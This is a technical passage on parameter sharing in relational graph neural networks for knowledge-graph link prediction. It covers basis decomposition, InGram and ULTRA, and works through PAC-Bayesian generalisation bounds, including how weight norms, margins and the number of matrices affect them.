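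Suppose the relation Patron_Saint_Of has only ten training triples and a full matrix for each direction. Ten triples are too few to determine the 250,000 numbers in each matrix. The encoder passes messages only along training triples, so each matrix acts on at most ten neighbour vectors. Ten vectors of length 500 are normally linearly independent, and a full matrix can then map them to any ten messages. The model can therefore learn a separate message for each training triple, which is a form of memorisation. Blocks of 5 by 5 restrict this somewhat, because they have only 2,500 free numbers, while ten arbitrary messages have 5,000 entries.

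With two bases, the relation has far less room. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have length 2. V_1 has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it copies the neighbour's vector, and V_2 has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two entries. If the coefficients of Patron_Saint_Of are 0.5 and −1, its matrix has rows (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5). A neighbour (2, 1) then sends the message

0.5 × (2, 1) − 1 × (1, 2) = (0, −1.5).

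The same two coefficients apply to all ten triples, so the model can't adjust one message without changing the others.

Suppose the gradient of the loss on the ten triples with respect to W_r has rows (0.2, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.4). A training step would change all four entries of a separate matrix. Under basis decomposition, the gradient for each coefficient is the sum of these gradient entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the basis matrix, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for V_1 and −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2 for V_2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the coefficients move to 0.44 and −1.02. V_1 and V_2 also change, but their gradients sum contributions from every relation, so the other 272,105 triples largely determine their values.

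With vectors of length 500, a two-layer encoder therefore has to fit only eight coefficients from the ten Patron_Saint_Of triples, two per direction in each layer, instead of a million matrix entries. R-GCN's decoder, DistMult, must fit another 500 parameters for the relation from the same triples. Basis decomposition doesn't reduce these, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues put an L2 penalty on the decoder instead. Sharing parameters in the encoder thus removes most, but not all, of the model's freedom to memorise the relation's triples.

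This sharing also makes many matrices unreachable. In the small example, no choice of coefficients gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which would pass on the first entry and drop the second. If Patron_Saint_Of requires that matrix, the model has to change a basis, which also changes the matrices of other relations.

Vashishth and colleagues applied the same decomposition to vectors, building CompGCN's relation vectors as weighted sums of a small set of basis vectors. With 50 basis vectors, the relation vectors for FB15k-237 require 48,750 parameters instead of 237,500.

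### One number for each relation

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-end Structure-Aware Convolutional Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*, went further with an encoder called WGCN. Each layer has a single matrix W, and each relation has a single learned weight α_r:

new h_i = σ( Σ α_r W h_j + W h_i ).

WGCN in effect gives relation r the matrix α_r W, which is basis decomposition with one basis. The entity's own vector passes through the same W with its weight fixed at 1. WGCN also treats the graph as undirected, so Capital_Of has the same weight whether the message goes from Washington_DC to USA or back. With vectors of length 500, a layer for FB15k-237 needs 250,000 numbers for W and 237 for the relation weights.

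A relation can now change only the strength of a message, or reverse its sign if the weight is negative. If W leaves vectors unchanged, a neighbour (2, 1) contributes (1, 0.5) through a relation with weight 0.5 and (4, 2) through one with weight 2. One neighbour through a relation with weight 2 has the same effect as two identical neighbours through a relation with weight 1, so the next layer cannot recover which relation was involved from the sum alone.

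Shang and colleagues' decoder also has a trained vector for each relation, so the one-number limit applies to how information moves through the graph but not to how the model scores a triple.

### No parameters for named relations

An encoder can also compute relation vectors from the graph, much as R-GCN computes entity vectors, so that it needs no parameters specific to any relation. *InGram* (Lee, Chung and Whang, 2023) builds a second graph whose nodes are relations. The strength of the link between two relations, called affinity, depends on how often they share a head entity or a tail entity. Entities that appear in many triples count for less.

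In the small graph of capitals, Vienna is a head of both Capital_Of and the reversed Contains relation. It is the head of two triples, and the formula divides by the square of that number, so Vienna contributes 1/4 to the affinity between the two relations. Austria is a tail of both and contributes another 1/4, for a total of 0.5. The affinity between Capital_Of and Contains in its recorded direction is zero. The graph's structure alone therefore links being the capital of a country with lying inside it.

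InGram starts with random vectors for all relations and entities and redraws them in every pass through the training data. These vectors can't store anything about Capital_Of, so training can improve only the rules for combining them. All relations share these rules, which consist of matrices and of attention weights that set how much each neighbour counts. For a new graph, InGram computes the affinities, draws new random vectors and applies the same rules.

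ULTRA, which Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, also uses a graph of relations, but distinguishes four kinds of link between relations that share an entity: head-to-head, head-to-tail, tail-to-head and tail-to-tail. Austria is the tail of a Capital_Of triple and the head of a Contains triple, so a tail-to-head link leads from Capital_Of to Contains. In a film database, a person can be the tail of Directed_By and the head of Born_In, which gives the same kind of link. ULTRA learns embeddings for the four kinds of link and none for the relations themselves.

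To answer the query (Vienna, Capital_Of, ?), ULTRA first gives Capital_Of a vector of ones and every other relation a vector of zeros. A six-layer network then passes messages over the graph of relations, so that each relation's vector describes its position relative to Capital_Of. A second network starts from Vienna and uses these vectors to score every entity as a possible tail. The first network has about 60,000 parameters and the second 117,000, however many relations the graph has.

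Galkin and colleagues trained one such model, ULTRA, on three graphs, including FB15k-237, and used it to predict links in 54 others. *A Prompt-Based Knowledge Graph Foundation Model for Universal In-Context Reasoning* (2024) compares ULTRA with a later model, KG-ICL, that also works on graphs it was not trained on. The transductive bound of Lee and colleagues does not cover predictions on new graphs. These models also lose knowledge tied to particular relations. Lee, Chung and Whang suggest that InGram loses to rule-based methods on two of their twelve datasets partly because it does not memorise patterns between known relations.

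### Sharing and size

The following table gives the parameter counts for each scheme on FB15k-237. Vectors have length 500, except in ULTRA. The counts include the parameters for an entity's own vector but exclude the decoder.

| Scheme | Learned numbers per relation, both directions | Learned numbers in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices | 500,000 per layer | 118.75 million |
| Block-diagonal, 5-by-5 blocks | 5,000 per layer | 1.44 million |
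| CompGCN | 1,000 in the whole encoder | 1.24 million in the first layer, 1 million in later ones |
| Basis decomposition, two bases | 4 per layer | 0.75 million |
| WGCN | 1 per layer | 0.25 million |
| InGram | 0 | 2.0 million for one relation layer and one entity layer |
| ULTRA | 0 | 0.18 million in the whole model, at length 64 |

The InGram figure is for one attention head and ten levels of affinity, and it leaves out the matrices before and after the layers. Lee, Chung and Whang used input vectors of length 32, so their models were probably much smaller.

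A model that shares more parameters across relations can still be larger. InGram has no parameters for any particular relation, yet with vectors of equal length it needs more parameters than R-GCN with two bases, because its attention mechanism has large matrices. On FB15k-237, a two-layer CompGCN has 2.24 million parameters, against 1.50 million for R-GCN with two bases, 2.00 million with three and 2.50 million with four. CompGCN is smaller only if R-GCN uses at least four bases. Vashishth and colleagues describe CompGCN as more parameter-efficient, but they compare growth rates, which leave out constant factors such as CompGCN's four matrices per layer.

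Most of the parameters that remain after sharing belong to the entities. R-GCN has an input vector of length 500 for each of the 14,541 entities, which adds 7.27 million parameters, nearly five times as many as in its two encoder layers with two bases. Sharing across relations does not reduce this number. InGram and ULTRA avoid these parameters because they learn no entity embeddings either.

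## How small norms shrink the bound

The bound of Lee and colleagues contains s, the largest Frobenius norm among a model's matrices, raised to a power that grows with the number of layers. The power comes from calculating how much random noise can be added to the trained weights before the model's scores change noticeably. Large weights in one layer amplify the noise from another, so a model with large norms can tolerate very little. Its posterior must therefore be narrow, and a narrow posterior far from zero has a large divergence from the prior.

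### The ReED framework

Lee and colleagues proved the bound for a general design called ReED (Relation-aware Encoder-Decoder), which includes at least 15 published models as special cases. Each layer of its encoder computes

new h_i = φ( W_0 h_i + Σ_r Σ_j S_r(i, j) × (W_r h_j + U_r z_r) )

new z_r = U_0 z_r.

Here h_i is the vector of entity i, z_r is the vector of relation r, and φ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. The graph matrix S_r contains the weight of each message through relation r, which is 1 under sum aggregation and a fraction under mean aggregation. Setting every U_r to zero gives R-GCN. Setting W_r to the matrix for the edge's direction, and U_r to minus that matrix, gives CompGCN with subtraction.

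The decoder has separate matrices for the labels "true" and "false". If h and t are the final vectors of head and tail, the score for one label is

- −‖ A_r h + B_r z_r − C_r t ‖ in a distance decoder, which covers TransE, RotatE and PairRE
- h · (D_r t) in a product decoder, which covers DistMult and RESCAL.

A model without an encoder has L = 0. Its entities enter the decoder as one-hot vectors, and the decoder's matrices contain the embeddings.

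### From noisy weights to the trained model

The Gaussian noise that turns a trained model into a posterior must change each score by less than a quarter of the margin gamma, with probability above one half. Lee and colleagues took this condition from *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017), which extended an older argument about linear classifiers to layered networks. The actual model's weights are not random, a point that *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes about a related result.

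A quarter is enough because each triple has two scores. If both move by less than gamma/4, the lead of the right label changes by less than gamma/2. Let gamma be 1, and suppose the trained model gets a triple wrong, with a lead of −0.1. The noisy model's lead is then below 0.4, so the triple counts as an error at a margin of 0.5. On the training triples the argument runs in the other direction. If the noisy model's lead is at most 0.5, the trained model's lead is below 1, so the triple counts in its margin loss. This gives a chain of inequalities:

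- The trained model's classification loss on the full set is at most the noisy model's margin loss there, at margin gamma/2.
- That loss is at most the noisy model's margin loss on the training set, plus the PAC-Bayes term.
- The noisy model's training loss is at most the trained model's margin loss on the training set, at margin gamma.

The proof discards all draws of the noise that move some score too far. Because these are fewer than half, discarding them at most doubles the divergence and adds a small constant. With m training triples out of n in the full set, the result is

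gap ≤ √( (1 − m/n) / (2m) × [ 2 × divergence + ln(4θ/δ) ] ).

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and θ is 3√(m(1 − m/n)) × ln m. For the Freebase sample and a δ of 5%, the logarithm is only about 12, so the divergence mainly determines the size of the bound.

The prior and the noise have the same standard deviation σ, so the divergence is the sum of all squared weights divided by 2σ². The proof therefore needs the largest σ that keeps the scores within a quarter of the margin.

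### Two layers and one relation

In this example, the graph has one relation, and a small network labels each entity as a capital or not. The first layer averages the input vectors of an entity's neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix W_1 and applies ReLU. The second layer averages these results over the neighbours and multiplies by W_2, which gives two scores. The input vectors have length at most 1, both matrices are 2-by-2 with Frobenius norm s, and gamma is 1.

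Now add a noise matrix to each of W_1 and W_2, and let u be the larger of the two noise matrices' spectral norms. After the first layer, an entity's vector has moved by at most u, since neither averaging nor ReLU can enlarge a change. The second layer stretches this movement by at most s + u. Its own noise also acts on the first layer's original output, which has length at most s, and so adds at most u × s. The scores therefore move by at most

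(s + u) × u + u × s = (s + u)² − s² = 2su + u².

The term 2su appears because computing the scores multiplies the noise in each matrix by the other matrix. For a product of K matrices, the same calculation gives (s + u)^K − s^K, which is about K × s^(K−1) × u when the noise is small.

With s at 2, the movement stays within a quarter of the margin if 4u + u² is at most 0.25, so u can be at most 0.0616. A standard result on random matrices then gives the noise level. It guarantees that N noise matrices with at most d rows and columns all have spectral norms below u, with probability at least one half, if

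u = σ × √(2d × ln(4Nd)).

In this network d and N are both 2, so u is 3.33σ and σ is 0.0185. The squared weights add up to 8, so the divergence is 8 / (2 × 0.0185²), or about 11,700. The table repeats the calculation with both norms halved. In the last row, m and n are the numbers of triples in the Freebase sample.

| | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted noise norm u | 0.0616 | 0.118 |
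| Standard deviation σ | 0.0185 | 0.0354 |
| Sum of squared weights | 8 | 2 |
| Divergence | 11,700 | 800 |
| Limit on the gap | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Halving the norms cuts the divergence by a factor of about 15. The smaller weights account for a factor of 4, and the stronger noise they permit accounts for nearly another 4. The limit on the gap depends on the square root of the divergence, so it falls almost fourfold, from above 0.2, the largest gap arithmetically possible, to well below it.

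For K matrices in a row, the bound is roughly proportional to s^K / gamma. Amplification by the other K−1 matrices contributes a factor of s^(K−1), and the length of the weights contributes one more factor of s.

### What several relations add

In a knowledge graph, an entity receives messages through many relations at once. For each relation r, let k_r be the largest row sum of the graph matrix S_r over all possible training sets. With sum aggregation, k_r is the largest number of neighbours that send messages to a single entity through r. If 1,000 people in the graph were born in Vienna, k_r for Born_In is at least 1,000. With mean aggregation, k_r is at most 1.

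A layer adds all these messages to the entity's own vector, and no matrix stretches a vector by more than s. Leaving relation vectors aside for now, the longest entity vector can therefore grow in each layer by a factor of at most τs, where

τ = 1 + Σ_r k_r.

This holds for activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, which never increase the distance between two inputs. In the small graph of capitals, an entity receives at most one message through each of the two relations, so τ is 3.

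The sum in τ can be larger than necessary. For link prediction, R-GCN divides each message by the entity's total number of neighbours, so the weights of all messages to one entity add up to at most 1 across all relations, and the argument would work with τ = 2. The theorem instead adds up the largest row sum of each relation, even if these belong to different entities or different training sets. With the 179 relations of the Freebase sample, its τ can reach 180.

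Relation vectors complicate the calculation further. Noise in U_0 changes the relation vectors, these change the entity vectors in the next layer, and the entities then pass the change on to their neighbours. Lee and colleagues therefore follow four quantities through the layers: the greatest length of an entity vector and of a relation vector, and the greatest change that noise can cause in each. A relation vector depends only on its own earlier values, so they solve for relations first and insert the result into the calculation for entities. With one-hot inputs, they obtain these limits after L layers:

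- length of an entity vector: (2τ^L − 1) × s^L
- change in an entity vector: (2τ^L − 1) × [ (s + u)^L − s^L ].

Without relation vectors, the factor in front would be τ^L. Relation vectors at most double it, for example from 9 to 17 when τ is 3 and the encoder has two layers. The dependence on s is the same as in the small network with one relation.

### The theorem for both decoders

A distance decoder such as TransE multiplies each final vector by one more matrix, so the path from an input to a score passes through L + 1 matrices. A product decoder such as DistMult multiplies the head's vector, a matrix and the tail's vector together. The head and tail vectors have each already passed through L matrices, so the score involves 2L + 1 matrices. Large norms therefore raise the bound faster for DistMult than for TransE when both follow the same encoder.

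For distance decoders, the theorem of Lee and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times

√( (1 − m/n)/m × [ N_w L² ζ² s^(2L) d ln(N_w d) / γ² + ln(θ/δ) ] ).

With one-hot inputs, ζ is 4τ^L − 1, and d, the largest vector dimension, is at least the number of entities. N_w, the number of learned matrices, appears because each matrix adds at most s² to the sum of squared weights and receives its own noise. For product decoders, (2τ^L − 1)⁴ replaces ζ² and s^(4L) replaces s^(2L). The simplified form keeps only the quantities that Lee and colleagues regard as dependent on the model.

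| | Distance decoder | Product decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices multiplied together | L + 1 | 2L + 1 |
| Power of s under the root, in the proof | 2L + 2 | 4L + 2 |
| Power of s under the root, in the theorem | 2L | 4L |
| Simplified form | L τ^L s^L √(N_w ln N_w) | L τ^(2L) s^(2L) √(N_w ln N_w) |

The theorem omits a factor of s² that appears in its proof. The explicit inequality in the proof has s^(4L+2) under the root for product decoders and s^(2L+2) for distance decoders. The extra s² comes from the sum of squared weights in the divergence. The last line of the proof drops it in moving to O-notation, which may absorb constants but not s. At s = 10, the theorem's norm term, after the square root, is therefore ten times smaller than the proof supports.

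The missing factor matters most for models without an encoder. With L = 0, the simplified form is zero for TransE and DistMult whatever their norms, so it can't justify normalising their embeddings. The explicit inequality has (L + 1)² or (2L + 1)² where the theorem has L², and it keeps s² under the root. Here, halving s halves the norm term of a model without an encoder, while with a two-layer encoder it divides the term by 8 for a distance decoder and by 32 for a product decoder.

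### A prior that fits an unknown norm

The standard deviation σ is also the width of the prior, so the analyst has to fix it without using the training data. But the best σ depends on s, which is unknown until training ends. Neyshabur and colleagues solved this with a grid of guesses, and Lee and colleagues do the same. They list several possible values of s in advance, calculate a σ for each and prove a separate bound that holds for every model whose s is close to that value. After training, the analyst uses the bound for a value near the actual s.

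The list can be short because the bound needs no proof at extreme values of s. If s is very small, every score is smaller than gamma/2 in absolute value, so no label can lead by more than gamma. The margin loss on the training set is then 1, and the gap cannot be positive. If s is very large, the bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially. For a distance decoder with a two-layer encoder on the Freebase sample, the largest relevant s is 7.7 times the smallest, and 14 guesses cover the range.

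All 14 bounds have to hold at once, so each may fail with probability at most δ/14. This adds a negligible ln 14, or about 2.6, to the logarithm in the bound, and the guarantee then covers whatever norm training produces. The bound therefore applies without weight normalisation, and a designer only needs to keep s small.

### Norm over margin

The simplified form omits gamma, so shrinking the norms appears to tighten the bound with no downside. Suppose we train a model with a two-layer encoder, ReLU and a product decoder, then halve every weight. Five matrices multiply together, so every score shrinks by a factor of 32 and every prediction stays the same. A triple on which the right label led by 0.8 now has a lead of 0.025. If gamma stays at 0.5, this triple becomes an error in the margin loss. Restoring the old margin loss requires shrinking gamma by a factor of 32 too, which leaves s⁵ /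 gamma unchanged.

The bound therefore improves only if the norms fall faster than the margin the model can reach. The comparison between s = 2 and s = 1 in the small network kept the margin gamma at 1 for both. If the s = 1 network were just a rescaled copy of the s = 2 network, its margins would be a quarter as large and the bound would be no better.

Rescaling also shows that the published theorem can't be right as stated. According to the theorem, this model's norm term is proportional to s⁴ / gamma. Doubling every weight and multiplying gamma by 32 would halve this term without changing any prediction. Repeating this would shrink the term towards zero, even for a model that had memorised its training triples. The explicit inequality in the proof avoids the problem because its power of s matches the number of matrices multiplied together.

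A norm constraint can lower the bound when it leads training to different weights rather than smaller copies of the same ones. For example, if training under a constraint halves all norms in the five-matrix model, their product falls by a factor of 32. If the margins fall only by a factor of 10, the norm term falls by a factor of 3.2. Such gains can be larger when activation functions saturate. Tanh, which CompGCN and WGCN use, barely changes when a large input is halved, since tanh(10) and tanh(5) are both almost 1. When tanh is saturated, halving the weights therefore reduces the scores by a smaller factor than the product of the norms.

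Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 images, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of the layers' spectral norms kept growing during training, even after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. Margins alone were just as uninformative, because they looked similar for true and random labels. When divided by the paper's norm-based measure of complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for the network with random labels.

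They also found that varying the strength of an L2 penalty did not visibly improve the normalised margins. A penalty that lowers the norms can therefore leave the ratio of norm to margin unchanged.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why a bound that contains the margin but no norms would fail. Scaling up the weights would raise the margin, and so lower the bound, arbitrarily far. TransE's training loss could be lowered in a similar way, which Bordes and colleagues prevented by fixing the length of entity vectors.

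### Earlier and later norm-based bounds

Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound with the product of spectral norms over the margin, multiplied by a correction for the size of each matrix. Their proof counts how many networks it takes to approximate all networks with given norms. Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar result through the simpler noise argument. For a network with L layers, at most w units per layer and inputs of length at most B, their limit on the gap is proportional to

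(B L / γ) × √(w ln(Lw) / m) × Π σ(W_i) × √( Σ ‖W_i‖_F² / σ(W_i)² ),

where σ(W_i) is the spectral norm of layer i and m is the number of training examples. A revised version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is always at least as good, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge.

This formula is more precise about norms than the one for knowledge graphs. It multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, while Lee and colleagues replace each one with s, the largest Frobenius norm in the whole model. Suppose three layers have matrices with norms of 1, 1 and 10, and each matrix's spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. The product is 10, but s³ is 1,000. Shrinking one of the two small matrices would lower the product but leave s³ unchanged.

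The bound is even looser for wide matrices. If three layers each have a 100-by-100 identity matrix, the product of spectral norms is 1, but s is 10 and s³ is again 1,000. This looseness is avoidable in the proof by Lee and colleagues, because noise grows with the spectral norms and only the sum of squared weights requires the Frobenius norm. A version that kept the two norms separate would much better justify spectral normalisation, which sets the spectral norm to 1 at any width.

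Small norms do not guarantee a good bound, even in the formula of Neyshabur and colleagues. They compared it with a classical bound based on the number of parameters, in the favourable case where the product of spectral norms (times B) is about as large as the margin. For L layers of w units each, the norm-based bound is lower only if each Frobenius norm is well below √(w/L) times the spectral norm. With four layers of 100 units, the ratio of the two norms has to be well below 5. A 100-by-100 matrix of random Gaussian numbers has a ratio of about 5, so the norm-based bound would be no lower for a network of such matrices. It is lower only if the weights have some structure, such as many similar units or a low rank.

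In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020) extended the argument to graphs with a single relation. They studied the classification of whole graphs, which they assumed were drawn independently from an unknown distribution. For graph convolutional networks, their bound equals that of Neyshabur and colleagues multiplied by d^((L−1)/2), where d is one more than the largest number of neighbours any node has. If the graphs have no edges, d is 1 and the two bounds are equal. In a data set of social networks where one node has 491 neighbours, the factor for a three-layer model is 492.

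Liao and colleagues also had to change the noise argument for graphs. ReLU can increase the spectral norm of the matrix of all node vectors, so they tracked the length of the longest node vector instead. Lee and colleagues adopted this step for entities and relations. Liao and colleagues' bound was tighter than an earlier one on most of the data sets they tried, but it was still far above 1 and so vacuous. They attributed some of the looseness to the worst-case assumption that every layer stretches the noise as much as its norm allows.

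*Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats noise differently. According to Lee and colleagues, its bound uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The loss must therefore be twice differentiable, so it cannot be a direct count of errors.

Later work has mostly changed the assumptions about the data. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) covers nodes that join the graph after training, which the transductive bound for knowledge graphs excludes. Its two-layer results require stronger assumptions about the graph's structure than its one-layer results. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* also has an inductive bound, which doesn't depend on the graph's size but can become arbitrarily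 large if the number of neighbours per node is unlimited. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a bound for labelling nodes in a single graph, which depends on how the graph matrix interacts with the nodes' features. The theorem for knowledge graphs uses only the largest row sums of the graph matrices, so its bound can't reflect such interactions.

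Lee and colleagues name attention as the main feature that ReED cannot yet represent. Their proof treats the graph matrices as fixed and adds noise only to the weights that multiply the vectors, but noise in the attention parameters of a model such as InGram would change the matrices too. Attention weights usually add up to 1, so the row sums would stay small, but the proof would also need a limit on how much weight noise can shift from one neighbour to another. Liao and colleagues had left the same question open for graphs with one relation.

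## How parameter sharing shrinks the bound

Parameter sharing is supposed to lower the bound of Lee and colleagues through N_w, the number of learned matrices. For a product decoder such as DistMult, with R relations and L encoder layers,

N_w = 2RL + 2R + 2L.

Each layer has two matrices per relation, one for entity vectors and one for relation vectors, and two more that all relations share. The decoder adds two per relation, one for the label "true" and one for "false". On the Freebase sample, with 179 relations and one layer, N_w is 358 + 2 + 358 = 718.

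### Where N_w enters the proof

N_w first affects the bound through the sum of squared weights in the divergence, which is at most N_w × s². When s = 10, this maximum is 71,800 for 718 matrices and 1,000 for 10.

N_w also affects σ, the standard deviation of the noise, because all the noise matrices have to be small at once. The spectral norm of a single noise matrix reaches u with probability at most 2d × exp(−u² / (2dσ²)), where d is the largest dimension in the model. The proof sums this bound over all N_w matrices and sets the total to one half, which gives the earlier formula u = σ × √(2d × ln(4 N_w d)).

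With one-hot inputs, d is 1,496, the number of entities. The limit u is then 214σ for 718 matrices and 181σ for ten, so σ can be 18% larger with ten matrices for the same u.

Reducing the number of matrices from 718 to 10 therefore divides the divergence by about 100 (71.8 × 1.39) and the bound's norm term by about 10. The simplified form, √(N_w ln N_w), overstates the latter reduction as a factor of 14 because it leaves d out of the logarithm.

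The table compares this gain with the gain from halving s. Each entry is the factor by which the change divides the norm term, for a product decoder with the margin held constant.

| Change | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut N_w to 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Replace the encoder's relation matrices with two bases per layer | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Halve s, by the explicit inequality in the proof | 8 | 32 |
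| Halve s, by the published theorem | 4 | 16 |

With one layer, cutting N_w to 10 shrinks the bound about as much as lowering s from 10 to 4.6. With two layers, halving s has a much larger effect, because the bound depends on s raised to a power that grows with depth, but only on the square root of N_w.

The second row is closer to what R-GCN does. Two bases replace the encoder's 358 relation matrices, but the decoder keeps its own 358, so N_w falls only to 362. The tenfold gain requires sharing parameters in the decoder too.

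Even the tenfold gain assumes that all 718 matrices have norm s. Suppose instead that 18 have norm 10 and the other 700, which belong to rarer relations, have norm 1. The squared norms then sum to 2,500, and replacing all 718 matrices with ten of norm 10 would reduce a bound that used this sum by a factor of only 1.9.

### Why the theorem does not cover basis decomposition

Lee and colleagues apply their "can explain" remark to CompGCN's parameter sharing and R-GCN's two decompositions, but they derive no separate bound for any of them. In the theorem, the number of relations and layers determines N_w, and every matrix receives its own noise. An R-GCN with two bases is a special case of this model in which each relation matrix is a combination of two others. The theorem therefore holds for it, but N_w is still 718. At equal s and margin, the bound is the same with and without sharing.

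The repair is easy when relations use identical matrices, as they do in CompGCN with subtraction. The perturbation argument holds as long as every noise matrix is small, even if the noise matrices aren't independent. A proof could therefore add noise once to each distinct matrix and count only the distinct matrices.

Block decomposition shares no parameters between relations, so it leaves N_w unchanged. It shrinks the bound by confining the noise to the blocks. For 5-by-5 blocks in a 500-by-500 matrix, the factor 2d in the formula for u becomes 2 × 5 instead of 2 × 500, so the same σ produces a noise norm one tenth as large. If every matrix in the model had this form, the norm term would fall by a factor of 10.

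Basis decomposition is harder because the coefficients are learned as well. With noise E_b in basis V_b and noise e_rb in coefficient a_rb, the matrix of relation r changes by

Σ_b ( a_rb E_b + e_rb V_b + e_rb E_b ).

The coefficients and the bases each amplify the noise in the other. A bound would therefore need a limit on the coefficients as well as on s. Otherwise, a designer could lower s without changing any predictions by halving every basis and doubling every coefficient.

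A rough calculation shows how much of the gain remains for the 179 matrices that act on entity vectors in one layer. Suppose that separate matrices would each have norm 10. Suppose also that sharing uses two bases of norm 10, with every coefficient equal to 0.5 or −0.5, so that no combined matrix has a norm above 10. Sharing then reduces the sum of the squared weights from 17,900 to 290. But each relation's matrix can move by about 254σ, compared with 204σ for separate matrices, so σ has to be about 20% smaller. The norm term for these matrices therefore falls by a factor of about 6, rather than the 11 or 12 suggested by simply replacing 179 with 2 in the theorem's formula.

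Parameter sharing also does not reduce τ, the factor by which a layer can amplify vectors, because each relation still sends its messages whether or not its matrix shares a basis with others. On the Freebase sample, τ remains as high as 180.

A sharper treatment of τ might even favour separate matrices. Suppose an entity receives one message of equal length through each of the 179 relations. If the noise in each matrix is independent, the errors partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √179, or 13, times a single error. Noise in a shared basis affects every message, so if the neighbours' vectors and the coefficients are similar, the errors point in similar directions and their sum is about 179 times a single error. The existing proof assumes this worst case for every model, so it does not reflect any advantage that separate matrices may have.

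The theorem also does not account for how the training triples are distributed over relations. It uses only the total number of triples, and its estimate of the squared norms makes the same allowance for a relation with ten triples as for one with 5,000. Schlichtkrull and colleagues expected basis decomposition to help rare relations in particular, but N_w does not capture any such benefit.

### Sharing a filter across an image

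Theorists have analysed sharing more directly for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and uses the same weights at every position. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, proved a bound that counts each filter weight once, however many positions use it. If the weights have moved a distance β of at least 5 from their starting values, the gap is at most

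C × √( (W × (β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

W is the number of trainable weights, n the number of training images, C a constant and 1/λ the margin. The distance β is the sum over layers of the spectral norm of each layer's change. In its basic form, the theorem assumes that images are drawn independently, inputs have length at most 1, and each layer has a spectral norm of 1 at initialisation.

A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 36,864 weights if it uses the same 3-by-3 filters at every position. It would have 37.7 million if every position had its own filters, and 4.3 billion if every output depended on every input. At equal β, sharing the filters lowers the bound by a factor of 32 compared with separate filters, and keeping them small lowers it by a further factor of about 11. The formula separates these two effects, which most comparisons combine.

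The proof relies on a lemma that covers any model whose outputs change by at most B times the change in its parameters, within a ball of radius one. Replacing W by the number of parameters and β + ln λ by ln B gives the general bound. A parameter used in many parts of a model still counts once. Its wider influence only raises B, and the bound depends on B through ln B. For basis decomposition, τ would therefore affect the bound much less. With one layer and a product decoder, τ² can reach 32,400, but its logarithm is only 10.4.

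The bound grows with the parameter count. On the Freebase sample, Lee and colleagues used vectors of length 96, so each first-layer matrix has 1,496 × 96 = 143,616 entries. Two bases and the matrix for an entity's own vector have 430,848 entries in total, while there are 41,873 training triples. Even with C and the logarithm set to 1, the bound would be 3.2. With 179 separate matrices instead of the two bases, it would be about 25. Sharing makes the bound much smaller, but it is vacuous in both cases. The lemma also requires independent examples, and this requirement fails when an encoder computes its vectors from the training triples.

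Ledent, Lei and Kloft (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, object that Long and Sedghi's bound stays large, in proportion to the number of parameters, even when the weights hardly move from their starting values. This is true of the formula above, but for β below 5 the theorem has another form, in which the parameter term shrinks with β. The bound of Ledent, Lei and Kloft also accounts for weight sharing, but depends on the norms of the weights instead of their number.

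A low parameter count does not guarantee a small gap in practice either. When Long and Sedghi widened a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error stayed almost flat as W grew. They suggest that the parameters of wider networks move less from their starting values, which would offset the larger W. The experiment varied the width but not the sharing, so it is only indirect evidence about sharing.

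### A proof that sharing saves examples

To prove that one model needs fewer examples than another, it is necessary to show that the other must fail with the same number of examples, which a smaller upper bound does not do. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, showed this for fully connected networks on two artificial tasks. A wide enough fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional one can, so the difference in examples needed has to come from training.

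In the first task, the input is 2d random Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares. If a fully connected network is trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights, rotating all the training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. The network therefore does no better on this task than on rotated versions of it, so to learn one it must be able to learn them all. This takes a number of examples proportional to d², whereas a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

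Training with the Adam optimiser lacks this rotation symmetry, but shuffling the input positions still doesn't change the learner's predictions. In the second task, which covers such methods, each input is a row of d pixels with two lit, and the learner must tell neighbouring pixels from pixels two places apart. If no training example lights pixels 500, 501 or 502, swapping 501 and 502 leaves the training data unchanged, so the learner cannot tell the pair (500, 501) from the pair (500, 502). With 1,000 pixels, such a learner needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. A convolutional network learns the task perfectly from seven examples with 95% probability, because what its filter learns at one position applies at all the others.

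Li and colleagues compare whole architectures, and convolution combines sharing with small filters, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. In the second task, sharing is probably essential, because separate small filters would stay untrained wherever no training example had a lit pixel.

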